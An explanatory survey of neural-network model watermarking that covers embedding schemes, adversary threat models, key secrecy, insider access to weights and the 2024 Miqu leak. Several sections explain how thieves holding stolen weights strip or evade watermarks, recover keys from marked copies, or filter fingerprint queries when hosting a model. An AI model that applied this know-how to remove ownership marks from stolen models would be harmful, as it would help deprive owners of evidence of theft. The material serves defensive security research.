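# What adversaries know about model watermarks: white-box access, insiders and side channels

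## Model watermarks and the secrets behind them

A model watermark is a mark that the owner of a neural network places in it to recognise copies later. It can give the owner evidence that a suspect model derives from the original, but it does not prevent copying. Whether that evidence survives depends on what the person who took the copy has, which includes the network's parameters and perhaps also a description of the marking method, the secret behind this particular mark, or an unmarked copy.

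A neural network's weights are the numbers stored inside it. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the results on through a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. The weights and the architecture (the plan of the layers) together make up the model, and anyone who has the file can run it, change it or pass it on. Large networks have more weights than their task demands. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) explains that this leaves many degrees of freedom in the exact values, so an owner can choose weights that do the task and also carry a mark.

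Owners watermark models because training a model costs far more than copying one. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) starts from the premise that theft may be impossible to prevent entirely, so owners need a way to trace stolen models. The commercial case for watermarks has grown as vendors license weights for use on customers' own machines. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, a language model with 117 billion weights that runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor. The paper also argues that a vendor with many licensees needs more than proof of ownership, which shows that a model was leaked but not who leaked it. Its scheme therefore gives each licensee a differently marked copy.

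A model watermark differs from the better-known watermark on generated text. *SEAL* (2025) describes watermarking text as content watermarking, which puts a statistical pattern into a model's outputs but does not protect the model itself.

### Embedding, extraction and the threshold

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a large comparison of marking methods for image classifiers, reduce a scheme to two operations:

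Embed(key, message, model) → marked model

Extract(key, model) → recovered message

The key is a secret value that both operations need. The message is a string of bits, which might encode the owner's name or a licensee's number. Some marks, called zero-bit marks, carry no message and can only be detected as present or absent. To check a suspect model, the owner runs Extract, calculates the share of recovered bits that match the original message, and declares the mark present if the share reaches a decision threshold.

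A threshold of 100 per cent would be too strict, because ordinary handling of a model can damage a few bits. It cannot sit near 50 per cent either, since an unmarked model will agree with about half of any message by luck. Take a mark of 64 bits and a threshold of 56 matches. If each bit that Extract reads from an unmarked model is an independent coin toss, the chance that the model passes is

P = [C(64,56) + C(64,57) + … + C(64,64)] / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

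where C(64,i) counts the ways to choose which i bits match. That is about one false alarm in 3.6 billion unmarked models. Zhang and Koushanfar (2024), in *EmMark*, a scheme for compressed language models, use the same kind of sum to state the strength of their mark.

*Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (2023) treats the opposite error, rejecting a genuine copy, in the same way. If modification has flipped each bit of a genuine copy independently with probability 5 per cent, the copy fails a check requiring 56 matches out of 64 about 0.4 per cent of the time. At a flip rate of 10 per cent, it fails about 19 per cent of the time. A lower threshold would catch more of these damaged copies but raise more false alarms. *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (2021) accepts 44 matches out of 64, for a false-alarm probability below 0.003. That may be tolerable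 for a single suspect model, but an owner who scanned a million unrelated models could expect up to 3,000 false alarms, compared with 0.0003 at a threshold of 56.

All of this rests on the coin-toss assumption, which holds for some schemes and fails for others. Lukas and colleagues tested it by generating 100 random keys of 100 bits for each scheme and checking them against 30 unmarked networks for one image dataset and 20 for another. They set thresholds at which about 5 per cent of unmarked models would pass. For the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, described below, the threshold was 58 bits on both datasets, as the coin-toss assumption predicts. For Blackmarks, a scheme that reads its bits from the way a network groups its answers, it was 62 bits on one dataset and 81 on the other. An owner who relied on the formula for Blackmarks would wrongly flag far too many unmarked models.

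### Three kinds of mark

*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) proposed the first explicit scheme for embedding a string of bits in a model's weights, in this case an image classifier's. The owner picks one layer and averages its weights over the layer's filters to get a list of numbers w, 576 of them in the main experiment. The key is a secret matrix X of random draws from a normal distribution, with one row for each bit of the message. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each number in w by the corresponding entry in row j and adds up the products. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

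To write the message, they train the network on a combined loss:

L = L_task + λL_mark

L_task measures errors on the ordinary task. L_mark is large when the sums fall on the wrong side of zero for the chosen message, and λ, set to 0.01, controls how much L_mark counts. Training adjusts the weights, but not X, until the sums fall on the side of zero that the message requires. Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits this way and read all of them back. The marked network misclassified 7.97 per cent of test images and an unmarked one 8.04 per cent, so the mark did not measurably reduce accuracy. Applying the key to an unmarked network produced a message with 53 per cent of its bits wrong.

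The combined loss was necessary at that scale. When Uchida and colleagues adjusted the finished weights without regard to the task, they could embed the full message only at settings that pushed the test error above 10 per cent. Larger networks tolerate such changes better. EmMark adds +1 or −1 to selected whole-number weights of a finished language model, and Zhang and Koushanfar measured no average loss of quality. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) also hides a keyed multi-bit message inside a language model, in directions that matter to the model's function.

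In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) watermarked networks by training them to give prearranged answers to a trigger set of 100 abstract images. They assigned each image a random class, such as "automobile", and mixed the images into the training data, two to a batch. The images and their labels form the key, and Extract shows the images to a suspect model and records its answers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the marked networks gave the prearranged answer for all 100 images, while an unmarked network did so for 7. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by no more than half a percentage point.

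Owners now watermark language models in the same way, using secret prompts instead of pictures and fixed replies instead of labels. Papers on language models often call the result a fingerprint, although the owner trains it into the model and it works as a watermark. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) points out that odd pairs of prompt and reply can look suspicious, and that a check requiring an exact match is fragile when a deployment alters the model's output.

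**A keyed perturbation.** Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, add a little random noise to the weights of a language model:

marked weights = θ + ε

Here θ is the original weights and ε is noise drawn from a normal distribution with a small standard deviation σ. In practice the noise is added to only part of a single layer. The noise, which is itself the key, very slightly shifts the probabilities of the model's next words, so every text the model writes carries a faint trace of it.

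To test a text, the owner feeds it to the unmarked model and computes the gradient g, the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that text more probable. Text from the marked model tends to have a gradient that leans towards ε. The test statistic measures the lean:

ψ = ⟨ε, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

The angle brackets denote the sum of products of matching entries, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. If the text is independent of the key, ψ follows the standard normal distribution, whoever or whatever wrote it. A threshold of 3.09 therefore gives a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. This guarantee is stronger than the one for Blackmarks because it relies on the owner's random draw of the key and requires no assumption about how unmarked models behave. The coin-toss formula fits the scheme of Uchida and colleagues for the same reason, since its key is also drawn at random. Neither guarantee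 holds if someone chooses the key after seeing the model or the text.

Block and colleagues designed GaussMark to identify machine-written text. It is a model watermark rather than a content watermark because its signal is in the model's weights and is copied with them. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), whose *MarkTune* refines GaussMark, observe that anyone who holds a model's weights can switch off a watermark that the text-generating software applies.

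### Two meanings of "white-box"

The literature uses "white-box" in two unrelated senses. An adversary with white-box access has the model's architecture and all its weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. In white-box verification, the owner must read the suspect model's weights or its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes) to check for the watermark, while black-box verification needs only queries.

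A single paper can use "white-box" in both senses. Lukas and colleagues call the scheme of Uchida and colleagues "white-box" because the owner must read the model's weights to verify the mark. They also call fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) "white-box" because the attacker needs the weights to do it. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) uses "white-box watermarking" to describe only the verifier's access, so the phrase does not imply that the mark resists an adversary who has the weights.

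The two kinds of access combine freely:

| | Owner can read the suspect model | Owner can only query it |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversary took the weights** | A leaked file circulates openly, or a court orders its disclosure | The adversary runs the stolen model behind a paid interface |
| **Adversary could only query the original** | An imitation, trained on the original's answers, becomes public | The adversary sells access to the imitation |

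Scholars disagree about how often an owner will be able to inspect the weights of a suspected copy. Boenisch considered white-box verification unrealistic in many scenarios because a thief who offers the model as a service exposes only an interface. Liu and colleagues make it their main method, arguing that courts commonly obtain model weights in commercial copyright disputes, and use queries for the preliminary review. The positions are compatible if the owner can first gather enough evidence through queries to persuade a court. Neither method helps against an adversary who runs the copy privately, because the owner then has nothing to inspect.

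An adversary with white-box access may still lack the training data, as Boenisch notes, and this access does not by itself include the owner's key or an unmarked copy of the model.

### What can be secret, and who holds it

An owner who marks a model acquires several pieces of information worth protecting, and they usually sit with different people.

| Possible secret | Example | Usual holders |
|---|---|---|
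| That a mark exists | The model carries a mark at all | The owner, and anyone who sees a public registration |
| The scheme | Uchida-style bits or a trigger set | The owner's engineers; the general method is often public |
| The location | Which layer or which weights | The owner, who may recompute it from the key |
| The key or trigger set | The matrix X, the 100 labelled images, the noise ε | The owner, and sometimes a judge |
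| The threshold | 56 matches out of 64 | The owner or a judge |
| The clean checkpoint | The saved weights from before marking | The owner's training staff, if it exists |

It is hard to keep a watermark's existence secret for long. Uchida and colleagues chose random entries for the matrix X because two simpler designs visibly distorted the distribution of the weights, while random entries left it looking unchanged. Boenisch reports that Wang and Kerschbaum later found detectable changes even so. Owners may also reveal a mark's existence deliberately, by registering a key in advance to prove that they did not invent it after seeing someone else's model. Adi and colleagues propose publishing a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the trigger set without revealing it. The commitment proves priority, but it also reveals that the owner has a mark to protect.

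Designers generally assume that the scheme is public. Adi and colleagues require their mark to withstand an adversary who knows the algorithm, and Uchida and colleagues released their code. EmMark's threat model, which is unusually explicit, gives the adversary the marked weights and the insertion algorithm, but not the original weights, the owner's signature or the random seed that helps select the marked positions. This keeps the positions hidden, because the owner recomputes them from the seed and data from the original model. A trigger set has no marked positions in this sense, because training determines which weights carry the behaviour.

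The owner may not be the only one who holds the key. Adi and colleagues acknowledge that their basic check exposes the trigger set, so they rely on a trusted judge to run it. In *GENIE* (2024), a scheme for networks that analyse graphs, the judge supplies the trigger set before the owner trains the marked model. The judge also posts a cryptographic hash of the set (a short digest that identifies the data without revealing it) on a public, time-stamped board, and computes the threshold if a dispute arises. This guards against a dishonest owner, but it also means that a second party has the key from the start.

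The threshold is the weakest secret on the list, because anyone who knows a mark's length and the false-alarm rate a court would tolerate can estimate it, as the 64-bit example shows. In that example, an adversary who knew the threshold would know that nine wrong bits would defeat the check, but not how to flip them. Owners may not know the exact figure either. Lukas and colleagues had to work out thresholds by experiment because the papers they surveyed gave no method for setting them.

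A clean checkpoint does not always exist. Li and colleagues point out that when an owner embeds a mark during the original training, there is never an unmarked version of the final weights. EmMark and GaussMark work on finished models, so an unmarked version does exist, and the owner has to keep it because the check uses it. Liu and colleagues assume that the base weights remain strictly confidential. With GaussMark, the clean checkpoint is as sensitive as the key, because anyone who has both the clean weights θ and the marked weights θ + ε can subtract to get ε.

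## Levels of adversary knowledge

Boenisch ranks the information an attacker may hold about a watermarked model in five steps, from weak to strong:

1. that a watermark exists
2. the model and its parameters
3. the watermarking scheme
4. some or all of the training data
5. some or all of the watermark itself, or of the trigger set

An attacker who knows only that a mark exists can do little except be careful about where the stolen copy appears. One who knows the scheme and holds part of the trigger set can target the mark directly. Attackers can also move from one level of knowledge to a higher one. Boenisch counts detecting a mark as an attack in its own right, the mildest of five kinds, because detection gives a thief information that helps to suppress, forge, overwrite or remove the mark.

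### Where a single ranking fails

An attacker at one level of this ranking often lacks something from the levels below it. Anyone can study the published scheme of Uchida and colleagues without having the weights of a model marked with it. GENIE's judge has the trigger set, the strongest item on the list, but not the weights. A thief can also have the weights and be unsure whether they carry a mark. *TATTOOED* (Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues, 2022), which presents a scheme that spreads a message across many weights, assumes an adversary who suspects a mark and tries the standard removal methods.

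Five yes-or-no facts can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, while a ladder with five steps allows only six, counting the attacker who knows nothing. Some of the other 26 make no sense, since nobody can hold a trigger set without knowing that a mark exists. Many are realistic, though, and some pairs of attackers can't usefully be ranked by how much they know. *ArmSSL* (2026), a scheme for encoders (networks that turn inputs into numerical features for other models to use), describes one attacker who knows the secret trigger pattern but not how the owner embedded it, and who can try to overwrite the mark with a new one. Another attacker knows the embedding procedure and the watermark samples but lacks the trigger, and can try to make the model unlearn the mark.

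Training data differs from the other items on the list because it is a resource, like computing power, and doesn't by itself reveal anything about the watermark. Papers disagree about which resource the thief is short of. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) gives the adversary the original training data but limits their computing power, on the grounds that a thief with plenty of it could train a new model instead of stealing one. Lukas and colleagues allow unlimited computing power but restrict labelled data to a third of the training set. They calculate that training a classifier from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, costs about $43 in rented processor time. For models of that size, a shortage of data seems the more believable reason to steal, though either shortage would be a believable reason to steal a large language model.

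### Access and knowledge as separate scales

A more flexible description comes from work on 3D scenes. Deng, Nakra and Wu (2026), in *Position*, list seven things an adversary may or may not have, and write the answers as a row of ones and zeros:

[original, marked copy, embedder, detector, queries to the detector, queries to the renderer, key]

The list carries over to neural networks almost unchanged. The original corresponds to the clean checkpoint and the marked copy to the marked weights, while the embedder and detector together make up the scheme. Queries to the detector correspond to requests for an ownership check, and queries to the renderer correspond to ordinary use of the model.

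Deng and colleagues define a white-box adversary as [0, 1, 1, 1, ?, ?, 0], where the question marks can take either value. This adversary has the marked copy and the full scheme but neither the original nor the key. A black-box adversary has at most query access, and "grey-box" covers everything in between. Someone who holds only a leaked key fits none of these three categories but can still be written as [0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1].

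Published threat models for model watermarks differ mainly in the adversary's access to the model and knowledge of the watermark. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) varied only knowledge of the watermark. They compared two adversaries who both have the stolen weights and half of a test set, but none of the training data. The non-adaptive adversary knows that the model carries a watermark but not which scheme produced it. The adaptive adversary knows how the scheme generates its trigger images, but has neither the source images nor the finished trigger set. Any difference in their success therefore comes from knowing the scheme.

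Other papers consider attackers who know part of the key. *MeMark* (2026), a scheme for spiking networks (whose units communicate in pulses), begins with an attacker who has the weights, understands the method and lacks only the key. The key includes a secret input, the positions to read and the message bits, and further tests give the attacker some of its parts. In *FLClear* (2025), which concerns models that several parties train together, the adversary can read and change every parameter, knows the whole procedure and may know part of one participant's watermark. *DeepTracer* (2025) builds each trigger sample from four of the model's ordinary classes. It considers one attacker who knows this method and another who also knows which classes were used.

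The table shows where these adversaries and some illustrative ones fall. It also includes the malicious host from *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025).

| Access to the model | At most that a mark exists | The scheme, but not the key | Part of the key | The whole key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Reader of a public registration | Reader of a published method | Finder of a few trigger images | Finder of a leaked key file |
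| **Queries only** | Ordinary customer | Lukas and colleagues, for attacks that imitate the model from its answers | Customer who has seen some of the triggers | The judge in GENIE |
| **Marked weights** | Pagnotta and colleagues; Lee and colleagues, non-adaptive | Lee and colleagues, adaptive; Lukas and colleagues; Nasery and colleagues; *MeMark*, main attacker; *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* | *MeMark*, stronger attackers; *FLClear*; *ArmSSL*, two partly informed attackers | *ArmSSL*, fully informed attacker |
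| **Marked weights and clean checkpoint** | Staff with access to stored models | Engineer who knows the method | Engineer who helped to embed the mark | Whoever embedded the mark |

One adversary is clearly stronger than another only if it is at least as far down the table and at least as far to the right. GENIE's judge and Lee and colleagues' non-adaptive thief cannot be ranked against each other, because only the judge can recognise the triggers and only the thief can change the weights. If they cooperated, they would have both the marked weights and the whole key, so two leaks that look tolerable separately can add up to a complete one.

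### The security game

Most of the published threat models sit in one cell, where the adversary has the marked weights and knows the scheme but not the key. Lukas and colleagues turn the contest in that cell into a game with five steps:

1. The game starts with two well-trained, unmarked models, M and M₀. The owner receives M.
2. The owner embeds a secret message in M with a secret key, which produces the marked model M̂.
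3. The adversary receives M̂ and changes it into M₁, which is meant to pass as unmarked.
4. A coin toss decides whether the owner now receives the altered copy M₁ or the unrelated model M₀.
5. The owner checks the model with the key and declares the mark present or absent. The adversary wins if the probability that the owner is right is no more than 0.5 + ε, where ε is a small margin.

Let d be the chance that the check recognises the altered copy and f the chance that it wrongly flags the unrelated model. Each model turns up half the time, so

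P(owner is right) = ½d + ½(1 − f) = ½ + (d − f)/2.

With d = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the owner is right 95 per cent of the time. If the adversary's changes reduce d to 0.05, the owner is right half the time, which is no better than chance. An owner who accuses everyone has d = f = 1 and is also right half the time, because the game counts false alarms as heavily as missed copies.

The adversary sees only M̂ in this game. The owner keeps the clean model M, the key and the message, so results from the game do not cover a thief who also takes the clean checkpoint. The altered copy must also remain useful. In their experiments, Lukas and colleagues count a removal as successful only if the copy loses at most five percentage points of accuracy.

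The adversary in this study knows the scheme but not the settings the owner chose for it. The adversary can still predict which settings a sensible owner would pick, because both sides know how well every version of an attack works against every version of the mark. No scheme in the study was robust under these assumptions.

The owner also gives a verdict only once, at the end, so the adversary cannot try a change, see whether the mark survives and try again. *PURA* (2026), a watermark for generated text, has the same explicit restriction that attackers receive no feedback from the detector. The attack would be easier if the adversary could consult the owner's check repeatedly.

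### An adversary who hosts the model

Nasery and colleagues study language models with fingerprints, most of them trained in by the owner. Their adversary has the weights and sells access to the model, while the owner can check for the fingerprint only by sending queries. They make four assumptions:

- The fingerprinting protocol is public, and the adversary can run the algorithm that generates fingerprints.
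- The randomness that went into the owner's own fingerprints is hidden.
- The adversary has all the weights and can run or change the model offline.
- The adversary cannot answer users with a different language model of the same quality.

The hidden randomness serves as the key. A host can generate any number of fingerprints of the same type and study how a model responds to them, but it does not know which prompts the owner will send.

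The assumption that the host has no equally good substitute matters because the host could otherwise have the substitute rephrase every answer, which would disrupt any check that looks for particular words. Nasery and colleagues argue that a host with such a substitute would have had no reason to steal the fingerprinted model. This is convincing for a leaked model that outperforms everything else the thief could run, but less so for one of several open-weight models of similar quality, because a host might use two of them together just to avoid paying for a licence.

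A host controls everything that enters and leaves the model, so it can also filter suspicious prompts or adjust replies without changing the weights. The game of Lukas and colleagues does not bring out these options, because its adversary hands over an altered model. Nasery and colleagues therefore evaluate the service as a whole, measuring the share of fingerprint queries that fail to verify and how much of the original model's accuracy the service keeps on four standard tests. Their attacks evaded almost every check for most of the ten schemes they tried.

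### Kerckhoffs's principle

The convention that only the key is secret goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who set out six requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). One was that the system should not need to be secret, so that the enemy could capture it without doing any harm.

*Watermarking security part I* (Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, 2005) argues that an evaluator should assume the adversary already knows the watermarking algorithm but not the key. Its main reason is that an analyst can calculate how uncertain the adversary is about a random key. For example, if the key is an ordered list of 64 positions chosen from 512, there are 512!/448! possible lists, or about 570 bits of uncertainty. Nobody can do a similar calculation for an unpublished algorithm, because there is no way to say how likely an outsider is to guess or discover it.

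The number of possible keys can overstate how hard it is to guess one that works. Bas and Furon point out in *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes* that an attacker does not need the owner's exact key if another works just as well. They therefore measure a scheme's effective key length by the chance of guessing any equivalent key, which may be much higher than the chance of guessing the original.

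Keys are also easier to replace than methods. An owner can give each model its own key, so a leaked key affects only that model, while a leaked method affects every model that relies on its secrecy. Replacing a leaked key protects only future releases, however, because copies already in circulation still carry the old mark.

Knowing the method helps an attacker. In *PURA*, the better-informed attacker can build a practice version of the watermarking system from the public description and design edits against it. *Pin It on Anyone* (2026), an attack on text watermarks, likewise assumes that the attacker knows everything except the key and calls this standard in the field. However, tests do not always reflect standard assumptions. Lee and colleagues found that the papers behind the 11 schemes they examined had not considered an adversary who adapts to the scheme.

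Cayre and colleagues note that the principle does not oblige anyone to publish, and some practitioners think it undervalues secrecy. The blog Financial Cryptography (2004) remarked that many systems get their security from obscurity and that the skill lies in knowing when to break the rules. This argument has some force for model watermarks. Lukas and colleagues found that the fastest way to remove a mark varied from scheme to scheme, so a thief who does not know the scheme may waste effort on methods that fail. Even a few months' delay could be useful if the owner replaces the model in that time.

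It is unclear how much time an owner gains by keeping the method secret. Lukas and colleagues found a combination of two general methods that removed all the marks in their study, and a thief could use it without knowing which scheme the owner had chosen. A thief with the weights can also work offline indefinitely, so the owner cannot tell when the delay has ended. The method is hard to keep secret once the owner uses the mark as evidence, since a court will want to know how the check works. Secrecy seems reasonable as an extra precaution, but an owner should not count it as part of the watermark's strength.

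### How much ignorance is worth: an experiment on images

Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, measured what happens to a watermark as the attacker learns more. They compared Broken-Arrows, a 2008 scheme that hides a signal in directions chosen by a secret key, with Videoseal and TrustMark, two recent schemes that use trained neural networks to embed and detect the mark. Few studies vary the attacker's knowledge so systematically, but all three schemes mark images, so the numbers do not carry over to marks in neural networks.

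They marked 200 photographs with each scheme at equal strength and set every detector to a false-alarm rate of one in a million. They then measured how much an attacker had to alter an image to erase the mark. They expressed this as a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), where a higher figure means a smaller alteration. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, the typical error is about a quarter of a level at 60 dB, two and a half levels at 40 dB, and eight levels at 30 dB.

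The attackers came in four grades:

- **White-box:** the attacker knows everything about the detector.
- **Black-box:** the attacker can submit images to the detector and receives yes-or-no answers, with a budget of 2,000 queries.
- **Oracle:** the attacker has no access to the detector and relies on a substitute, such as a model that scores image quality.
- **Blind:** the attacker applies general processing, such as heavy compression, with no feedback at all.

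All three schemes held up well against blind attackers, who had to degrade images to 30 dB or worse. Videoseal did slightly better than Broken-Arrows, and TrustMark came last. Against oracle attackers, Broken-Arrows was the most secure if the image had to stay above 35 dB, and Videoseal was better if the attacker accepted more damage. Broken-Arrows was much stronger than the other two against black-box attackers. To erase every mark, they needed distortion nearly 15 dB worse for Broken-Arrows than for Videoseal or TrustMark, which is more than five times the pixel error.

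White-box attackers erased the newer marks at close to 60 dB, with changes too small to see. Erasing Broken-Arrows took more distortion, at about 40 dB, even though the attackers also had the key. Gesny and Giboulot supplied it so that they could calculate the best possible attack exactly, and they acknowledge that this was unfair to Broken-Arrows. The newer schemes have no separate key to withhold, so anyone who obtains the detector has the whole secret.

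White-box attackers needed less pixel error than blind attackers to defeat both schemes, by a factor of at least 30 or so for Videoseal and about three for Broken-Arrows. Videoseal's good result against blind attackers therefore depended heavily on what they didn't know, and a test using only blind attackers would have ranked it first. The comparison leaves out cropping, rotation and other geometric changes. It also gives no credit for carrying long messages, which is what the newer schemes are mainly designed to do.

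### What marked copies reveal about the key

An adversary who starts without the key may be able to work it out from several works marked with it. Cayre and colleagues classify these attacks by what the adversary can observe. In a watermarked-only attack, the adversary sees only the marked works. In a known-message attack, they also know the message hidden in each one. In a known-original attack, they have both the marked and unmarked versions of each work. The security level is the number of observations needed to estimate the key.

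In a small example of how the attacks differ, the original is the string 01001011, the message is 1101 and the key is the list of positions 2, 8, 5, 3. The owner writes the message bits into those positions in that order, which gives 01100011.

An adversary with the original can compare the two strings and see that positions 3 and 5 have changed. Positions 2 and 8 stay hidden because they already held the right bits. On average, each further pair exposes half of the positions still hidden, so six pairs reveal about 63 of the positions in a 64-position key. The comparisons do not show the order of the positions in the key, so the adversary can erase messages but cannot read them or write convincing new ones.

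An adversary who has the message but not the original knows that the message's first bit is 1, so that bit must be in position 2, 3, 7 or 8. Every new marked work with a known message rules out about half of the wrong candidates. If there are 512 positions, nine works leave about two candidates for each bit. This attack also recovers the order of the bits, and eventually lets the adversary read, erase and write messages at will.

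An adversary who has only marked works learns nothing about the key in this scheme, however many they collect, provided that the originals and the messages are random. If the owner hides the same message every time, the adversary can find the key positions because they are the ones that never change.

These classes have fairly direct counterparts for neural networks. Cayre and colleagues also name situations they leave for later study, two of which matter here.

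| What the adversary observes | Counterpart for a neural network |
|---|---|
| Marked works only | One or more marked models that share a key |
| Marked works and their messages | Marked models whose hidden owner names or licence numbers the adversary knows |
| Marked works and their originals | Marked weights and the matching clean checkpoints |
| Marked works and poorer versions of the originals | A marked model and the public base model from which the owner developed it |
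| Several marked versions of one original | Copies that different licensees have pooled |

Cayre and colleagues explain that an adversary who already has the original would still attack the marked version to get the key, which helps in attacking other works. The same applies to a thief who has one clean checkpoint and wants to strip the marks from the owner's later models.

TATTOOED is the closest match, because it borrows a technique called spread spectrum, which Cayre and colleagues also analyse. The owner calculates

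marked weights = W + γCb,

where W is the clean weights, b is the message written as +1s and −1s, and γ is a small number that sets the strength. Each column of C is a secret random code for one bit. As with GaussMark, subtracting the clean weights exposes the mark, here γCb, though not the individual codes. If the owner has put the same message into another model of the same size with the same key, that difference is the mark there too, and one pair is enough to remove it. If the messages differ, the analysis by Cayre and colleagues implies that the adversary needs at least as many pairs as there are codes to recover them all, and even then cannot tell their order or sign. TATTOOED uses hundreds of codes, and few vendors will ever release hundreds of models under one key.

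The main difference between media and models is the number of marked examples an adversary gets. A film provides thousands of marked frames, while a model vendor may release only a handful of marked models. *Achieving subspace or key security for WOA using natural or circular watermarking* shows that ordinary spread-spectrum marks are insecure even against someone who sees only marked works, but the statistical methods need many examples. A single model may reveal little. In the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, someone who knows the message learns only the sign of one weighted sum for each row of 576 random numbers in the key.

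The classes fit trigger sets less well, because subtracting the clean weights from the marked ones does not produce a picture or a prompt.

Services that mark generated text for many users are closer to the film than to the single model. The attacker in *Pin It on Anyone* has the unmarked base model and several accounts whose hidden identifiers they know. The provider marks text from all these accounts with one key, so the known-message and known-original attacks apply together. According to the paper, a provider could deny this attacker the information they need by keeping the identifiers secret, withholding the model's word probabilities or keying each account's labels separately.

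## How insiders obtain model weights

Most of the threat models above assume that the adversary already has the marked weights, but in practice the adversary has to get them first. An outsider must break into a system to get a copy, whereas an insider already has some legitimate access to the model or to the secrets of its watermark. Insiders include the developer's staff, contractors, cloud hosts, outside evaluators and early customers.

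A copy of a model's weights is valuable because running a model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that someone with the weights can run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). They would also need the model's architecture, but the structure of the weights might reveal it.

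### Which roles give access to what

The table shows what each role usually provides, though companies differ. "The scheme" in it means inside knowledge of how the owner marked this particular model and excludes published methods, which anyone can read.

| Role | Usually gives | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff who embed the mark | Both weights and scheme | None while they are doing that work |
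| Other research staff | Weights | Neither, if they can only run the model through an interface |
| Infrastructure staff | Weights | Neither, if they work on unrelated systems |
| Contractors | Neither | Weights, if they maintain the servers that hold them |
| Cloud hosts | Weights | Neither, if the hardware keeps the weights encrypted |
| Outside evaluators | Neither | Weights, if they study the model's internals |
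| Early-access customers | Weights, if they run the model themselves | Neither, if the vendor hosts it |
| Participants in federated training | Both | Weights only, if one party handles the marking |

RAND points out that few uses of a model require free access to its full weights. A company can therefore give most researchers an interface that lets them run the model but not copy it. The people who embed the watermark are an exception because they have to change the weights, and they know how the watermark changes them. Infrastructure engineers manage storage and servers, so they may be able to access the weights without knowing that they contain a watermark.

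A model's weights are easier to guard than the scheme used to watermark them. The weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) can take up terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the know-how that improves AI systems, which is held in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A watermarking scheme can leak in the same way, since an engineer could explain the method of Uchida and colleagues to a friend in a few minutes.

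A contractor's access depends on the job. Someone who labels training data needs neither the weights nor the watermarking scheme, while someone who maintains servers may have the same access as the company's engineers. A cloud host's machines hold the weights whenever the model runs on them, but the host doesn't need to know about the watermark.

Outside evaluators usually test a model by sending it prompts. In the public log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a plan from October 2024 to adjust safeguards for vetted partners in cases such as safety testing. Under such an arrangement, the model may answer questions it would otherwise refuse, but the tester does not need the model's weights. An evaluator who studies the model's internal activations needs more access, and one the owner hires to test the watermark also needs details of the watermarking scheme.

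An early-access customer gets the weights if the vendor delivers the model to run on the customer's own machines. Anyone at the customer's company who can open the file then becomes an insider, although the owner has probably never met or vetted them.

In federated training, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends the changes to a server, which combines them and distributes the updated model. Participants therefore hold the weights by design, and those who help watermark the model also know the watermarking scheme. An ordinary participant may have the same access and knowledge as the adversary in *FLClear* without breaching security.

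### The Miqu leak

The clearest public example of an insider releasing a watermarked model began around 28 January 2024. A user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of a language model, miqu-1-70b, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the same day an anonymous user posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. VentureBeat reports that the model used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company. It also did unusually well on tests, approaching GPT-4 on one. Some users guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized".

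Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on 31 January that the model was the company's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and described the leaked file as a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had made the old model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so it could quickly start working with a few selected customers.

A quantised model stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes it smaller and easier to run. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from 140 gigabytes to 35. Customers' copies can therefore be far smaller than the terabytes RAND considers, and easier to share.

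Mistral has never published the scheme or said whether the mark identified the source of the leak, and Mensch's statement fits several explanations. If each customer had received a differently marked copy, the mark could have identified the customer whose copy leaked. If every copy carried the same mark, it could only confirm that the model was Mistral's, and the company must have found the customer in some other way, perhaps from access records or a confession. With only a few customers to ask, Mistral may not have needed a watermark. Miqu is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that watermarks can trace a leak.

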